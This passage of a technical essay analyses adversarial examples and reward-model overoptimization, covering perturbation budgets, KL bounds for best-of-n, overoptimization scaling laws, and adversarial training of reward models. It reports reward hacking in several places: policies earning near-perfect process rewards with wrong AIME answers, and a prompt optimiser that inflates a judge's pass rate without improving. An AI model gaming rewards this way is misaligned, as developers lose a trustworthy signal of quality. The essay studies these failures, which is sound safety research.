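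The score can remain useful well outside the radius. Gaziv and colleagues trained their network at a radius of 3, and images optimised with it at a budget of 30 still steered people towards the chosen class. This is a better test than Santurkar and colleagues' large budgets, which their runs may never have come close to reaching. Gaziv and colleagues gave the search enough steps to travel 40 to 80 times its budget, so the budget could limit it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats their result as a sign that better training might eventually remove adversarial examples. That hope is reasonable, but people still chose another class about 40% of the time at a budget of 30.

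Multiplying the radius by a fixed factor does not make the rule work either, because people began to choose the target at 3 times the radius for one of these networks and at 1.1 times for another.

Addepalli and colleagues found that, with some methods, training at a larger radius may not improve robustness at that radius. Researchers choose the training radius partly for how well training works at it, so there is little reason to expect a score to stop tracking human judgement at exactly that radius.

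### A distance that tracks human judgement

A better limit would allow large changes to an image that don't affect its class, and would count small changes that do affect it as large. Addepalli and colleagues describe the corresponding ideal for a classifier, which should change its label exactly when people would change theirs, but may give any label to images that people can't label.

LPIPS, the distance based on a network's internal activations, failed to separate the first two cases when computed with a standard network but worked well with an adversarially trained one. This is encouraging, but it makes the limit depend on another robust network. If that network shares errors with the classifier, the optimiser could exploit both at once.

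Muthukumar and colleagues avoid learned features by measuring the direction of a change. For a photograph x and a training picture x̃ of another class, they treat

u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖

as an unsafe direction, and they rate a change δ by how closely it aligns with any such direction.

Alignment separates random noise from directed changes very well. Random noise of l2 size 30 typically moves a 224 by 224 picture only about 0.08 along any given direction, while a step of 30 straight towards another photograph moves the picture the full 30 in that direction. The allowed changes also form a convex set, so PGD can project onto it efficiently.

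But the result for blending in photographs suggests a weakness in a limit based on alignment alone. Blending moves a picture straight towards a photograph of another class, so no change of the same size can be more closely aligned. Yet in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, blending hardly affected what people saw, while changes of the same size guided by a robust network had a large effect. The limit would therefore treat blending as at least as dangerous as the network-guided changes.

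### A measured error curve

A user can instead measure the error directly. Keeping the classifier, the optimiser and the kind of starting picture fixed, they run the search at several budgets and show the results to people. They then compare the score at each budget with the share of people who see the chosen class, and can choose a budget at which the gap is small enough.

This is easier than bounding the worst case, because an optimiser may not find the worst picture within reach. Wahi makes the same distinction for language models, between the largest possible gap and the gap that optimisation actually produces. A small change can exploit an error near the starting picture, while a long search may pass through regions where the evaluator is accurate.

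Gaziv and colleagues' experiments come close to providing such a curve. They prepared pictures at 14 budgets from 0.1 to 50 and had at least two people judge each picture they analysed. However, they mainly compared people's choices with a surrogate network's, which doesn't give the gap between the guiding network's score and human judgement. Their other tests indicate how far such a curve might transfer. At a budget of 30, success fell only moderately when the starting photographs came from other sources, and it was lower on average when the team steered pictures towards new animal classes.

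An average can hide rare failures. If 300 random results contain no fooling image, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 1,000 searches would produce about ten fooling images, and someone who keeps only the highest-scoring result might select one of them. Whoever measures the curve should therefore judge images selected the same way the user will select them.

The need for human answers is also a limitation. A reader replying to *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubts that nearby cases can be assumed to share a label when the label is for something as hard to judge as how good a situation is. Asking people about each new case would avoid the assumption, but the reader warns that this is slow and that people's own judgements may have adversarial examples.

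The curve may not give a single maximum distance either, because the gap between the network's labels and people's can be widest at a moderate distance, where the network has switched to the new class but most people have not.

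## Reward models and the dispute over robust learning

Measuring an error curve takes many human judgements. Training a language model can produce millions of responses, more than people could judge. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. They then train the language model to raise this number, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward is a proxy for human preference, much as a class score is a proxy for what people see.

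Reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use the standard loss:

L = −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here R is the reward, x the prompt, y₁ the preferred response and y₂ the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference in reward into a predicted probability that people prefer y₁, which is about 88% when y₁'s reward is 2 higher. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, just as adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the output of softmax.

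### From pixels to probabilities

Small changes are harder to measure in text than in images, because a word can't change by 0.01 as a pixel value can. Counting changed words doesn't help much, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete rewrite may keep its meaning. In an example from Wahi, an optimiser revised the instructions given to a language model, and one revision adopted the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

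Researchers instead measure how far the whole distribution of responses has moved. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) the probability after optimisation. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the Inception Score:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a multiple of this divergence, which discourages the model from drifting far.

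A KL limit is a search budget with no matching training radius, because the loss above does not train the reward model to be correct within any given divergence. The limit also restricts responses according to how rare they are under the starting model, regardless of their quality. If the starting model gives some response 1% of the time and the optimised model always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. A budget of about 4.6 nats therefore allows the model to switch entirely to any response that the starting model gives at least 1% of the time, however bad it is.

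### The divergence of best-of-n

The simplest way to optimise a reward needs no further training. Best-of-n draws n responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest reward. Its divergence has a simple upper bound, which Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the share of the starting model's responses that score below a given one. For a random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n responses could be the winner and the other n − 1 must score lower. The divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact if no two responses tie, and ties only lower the divergence.

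For n = 16, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is only 5.91, but this small increase can make errors in the reward model much more likely to be exploited. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses exploit such an error and get the highest rewards. Best-of-16 then returns one of these responses about 15% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so more than 99.99% of the time.

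### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes with divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the training pairs for smaller proxy reward models, and the team then optimised responses against each proxy and scored them with the gold model. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting value:

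best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. At first the gold reward rises with the proxy reward, but it later peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to its starting value at 25 nats.

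Larger proxy reward models did better. In the formula for best-of-n, halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to four times the divergence, but the curve still falls after the peak. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Reward Under Attack* that increasing model size delays the decline but does not prevent it.

The gold model is itself a network, so the curves show departure from its scores, not directly from people's judgement. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a safe number of nats for one method may be a poor guide for the other.

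### Distance caps the error but does not rank it

Wahi makes that point general. Let g be the average proxy reward minus the average true reward, and suppose the proxy's error on any single response lies in an interval of width M. Then optimisation can change g by at most

M √(KL/2)

The average error can change by at most M times the share of probability that has moved, and Pinsker's inequality limits that share to √(KL/2). For best-of-2, the limit on the change is 0.31M. At 2 nats, which best-of-n can reach with only 20 responses, the limit is M, already the largest possible change. Like the Lipschitz bound for images, this bound is valid but stops being informative after little optimisation.

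The bound also doesn't show which of two optimisers is more likely to exploit the proxy. In Wahi's counterexample, the starting model gives each of three possible responses a third of the time. All three are worthless, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1. One optimiser can change the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280 nats from the starting model. This lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15, because the model gives the overrated response less often. The other can change them to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, which raises the error to 0.4 even though the divergence is only 0.013 nats, about 1/21 of the first optimiser's.

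A second example has five responses and two faulty proxies. Proxy A overrates two poor responses that the starting model rarely gives, and proxy B overrates a worthless response that the model gives half the time. The table shows the results of applying best-of-n to Wahi's probabilities and rewards.

| n | KL at most (nats) | True reward, using proxy A | True reward, using proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
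| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

At n = 8, the true reward is highest with proxy A but close to zero with proxy B. A stopping point chosen by divergence alone would therefore work for proxy A but fail badly for proxy B. The numbers are invented, so they show only that such cases are possible.

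### What a known correlation can guarantee

Developers can use information about how good the proxy is as well as limiting distance from the starting model. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the developer knows the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. They train the model to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. They measure distance by the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the starting model's outputs.

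Let P be the average proxy reward after optimisation, in standard deviations above its starting average. Liu and colleagues proved that the true reward, measured in its own standard deviations, changes by at least

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The formula works like Pythagoras' theorem. The optimiser's move has length χ, with a component P in the direction the proxy rewards and a component √(χ² − P²) at right angles to it. The true reward has a component r in the proxy's direction, and its remaining component, √(1 − r²), could point in any direction at right angles to the proxy's. In the worst case, it points directly against the move's perpendicular component.

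Their agents take many actions in an environment, but the formula also covers a single response. For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1 when there are no ties. The next table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and proxy rewards that follow a bell curve. The last column also assumes that the two rewards follow a joint bell curve, which resembles the benign case of Goodhart's law.

| n | KL (nats) | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true change | True gain, joint bell curve |
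|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 1.03 | +0.54 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 1.77 | +0.19 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 | 2.34 | −1.17 | 1.88 |

With 64 responses, the guarantee does not rule out a serious loss, though the actual result may be a large gain. The correlation on ordinary outputs does not determine which will happen, just as a classifier's accuracy on photographs does not determine how it responds to optimised pictures. The guarantee also holds only if the optimised agent keeps to behaviour that the starting agent sometimes shows. Otherwise, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

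In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method, ORPO, which penalises chi-squared divergence without considering the worst reward. This is partly expected, since their method optimises the worst case directly. They also report higher average returns and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is more useful evidence because a developer will seldom know the correlation exactly.

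### Adversarial training without a radius

Adversarial training for images searches a ball around each photograph, assuming that the label stays the same within it. Bukharin and colleagues instead used a language model to search. They trained it to write responses that a target reward model rated above average but a second reward model rated very low, and kept the responses on which the two reward models disagreed most.

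This search succeeded more than 80% of the time on three leading reward models. It found plainly bad responses with high rewards, including some with random text in the middle. The team paired such responses with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary ones as better, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the search no longer succeeded, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before signs of exploitation appeared.

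The method depends on the second reward model, which acts as a surrogate. If both models overrate the same kind of response, the search doesn't favour it, and training won't correct the error. In a test with a gold reward model, the two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data, yet this exposed many errors.

In the same test, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold reward on responses from the adversarial search, but almost none (−0.05) on the starting model's ordinary responses. A surrogate can therefore help to detect a search that has gone badly wrong, but penalising every small disagreement during training may mostly add noise.

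*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training and used the resulting reward models to train language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The language models drifted less from their starting points than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and drifted least when the adversarial training was strongest. In one comparison, a language model acting as judge preferred the trained 8-billion-parameter model 57.7% of the time and the original 37.3%. Increasing the adversarial training beyond medium strength did not significantly increase the judge's preference for the trained model. The judge is another learned proxy, so human ratings would be better evidence. Wahi's counterexample shows that smaller drift does not prove reliability either.

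A reward model can also score responses too low. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains reward models adversarially to avoid overrating responses, but warns that too much pessimism underrates good behaviour and excludes it from training. Bukharin and colleagues' method runs a similar risk, because it labels an unusual response as worse without a human check. It would mislabel an excellent answer that only one of the two reward models scored highly. The method's high success rate suggests that this is uncommon among the responses its search found.

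### Reward models for reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues tested three such models for mathematics under increasing pressure: fixed edits to solutions, a gradient search for text that raises the reward, and reinforcement learning.

Rewording a solution or changing its length usually altered the reward by less than 0.1, as it should. When a solution was paired with the wrong question, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model typically lowered the reward by about 0.8, but the Qwen model of the same size often did not lower it at all.

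The gradient search added up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to flawed solutions. This raised the average reward given by the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 0.237 to 0.954. On problems the search had not used, the same tokens raised the reward from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's reward rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and Qwen's fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues think Qwen was more resistant because it uses the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another's falls.

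Resistance to the gradient search did not carry over to reinforcement learning. The team trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the process reward as its only feedback. Rewards passed 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct, and about 43% of the gain in reward came from style. With Skywork's reward, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. With Qwen's, it wrote very little and avoided errors by doing no real mathematics. A model this small solves few AIME problems, so it may have had little chance to earn the reward with correct solutions, but the reward still failed as a proxy for correctness.

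### Will better training remove the errors?

In 2018, the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether such errors are permanent, in an exchange Zack M. Davis quotes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected that a boundary learned from human-labelled examples would keep irregularities that a strong optimiser could exploit. Christiano replied that adversarial training should work with enough capacity and data. He said that classifying every perturbed picture correctly probably takes more capacity, and so more data, than classifying most of them correctly.

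The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues bears most directly on Christiano's claim. They estimate that robust accuracy levels off close to human accuracy, which supports the claim in principle, although getting near that ceiling would take an impractical amount of computation. Gao and colleagues found gains from larger reward models, which also supports the claim, but they did not train those models adversarially.

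Christiano's claim is about small changes to photographs, while Yudkowsky's worry extends to anything an optimiser can reach, so both could be right. The noise-like pictures that Salvatore and colleagues obtained from robust networks support Yudkowsky's expectation for current networks, but they hardly test Christiano's claim, because they are not small changes to photographs.

Gaziv and colleagues found that robust networks' perturbations changed what people saw, which Davis read as favouring Christiano. If the network's boundary had kept only arbitrary irregularities, crossing it should not have moved people towards the chosen class. This is a good argument that adversarial training improves the boundary, but weaker evidence that more training would make it match human perception, since people still needed about twice the perturbation that a surrogate network did.

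A comment under the essay gives a reason for doubt that applies even to simple data. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet most axes of its ellipsoidal boundary had the wrong length, so misclassified points still existed on the spheres. This supports Yudkowsky's view of ordinary training, because it shows that such training can reach near-perfect measured accuracy without finding a very simple rule. It doesn't show what adversarial training with enough capacity would do.

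In the leading reply to Davis, Wei Dai objects that adversarial training may only treat symptoms, and that it needs two things a developer may not have. One is a list of the changes an attacker may make. If the "attacker" is a very capable AI system searching for actions that score well, it is unclear what the list could leave out. The failure of l2-trained networks on bent pictures supports this part of the objection. Bukharin and colleagues avoid a fixed list by letting a language model write anything, but their search still covers only what that model learns to write.

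The other requirement is true labels for strange inputs, which nearby examples may not supply. Bukharin and colleagues treat the unusual response as the worse one, which works for obvious nonsense. This rule would be much less safe for proposals whose quality people cannot easily judge, which are the cases that concern Wei Dai.

Another reader of the essay doubts that the true boundary is always smooth. A tiny change to a business plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds, so even a perfect predictor would have an irregular boundary. The reply in the discussion was that a function from plans to profits exists, and that failing to learn it is a limitation of the tools. Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 classes lie far apart weakens the objection for images, but nobody has measured anything similar for business plans.

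John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, questions whether adversarial examples are the right test. An adversary looks for inputs that the model gets wrong, which need not be the high-scoring inputs that an optimiser looks for. Suppose one classifier is 99% accurate, another is 99.9% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the first is wrong about 10 times in 11, so anyone with the better model can find errors in the worse one. Full robustness would then require perfect accuracy, which a useful optimiser may not need.

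Bukharin and colleagues' figures support the distinction. Under a strict definition, a response counted as a failure only if its proxy reward was above average and its gold reward was far below average. Their adversarial search found such responses for 93% of training prompts. Ordinary optimisation, run for three times as many steps as gave the best results, produced them for only 3%. But the near-perfect rewards for wrong AIME answers came from reinforcement learning without an adversary, so ordinary optimisation can also make a proxy useless.

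As a more direct test, John_Maxwell proposes giving an AI system noisy examples of an unknown function and asking it to find the input with the highest value in a region where it has few or no examples. Most inputs would have negative values, and the system could abstain and score zero. Unlike robust accuracy, this test would measure the harm done by the input the system chooses.

Salvatore and colleagues draw a more pessimistic lesson from images. After more than a decade of work on adversarial examples, even the most robust networks accept far more pictures than people do. They argue that making an AI system behave well across all possible text and images may be harder still. They expect that, for any given next word, very many meaningless sequences would make a language model predict it with high probability, and they cite earlier work that used such sequences to fool automated graders.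 Their warning about language is reasonable, but they have measured only pictures.
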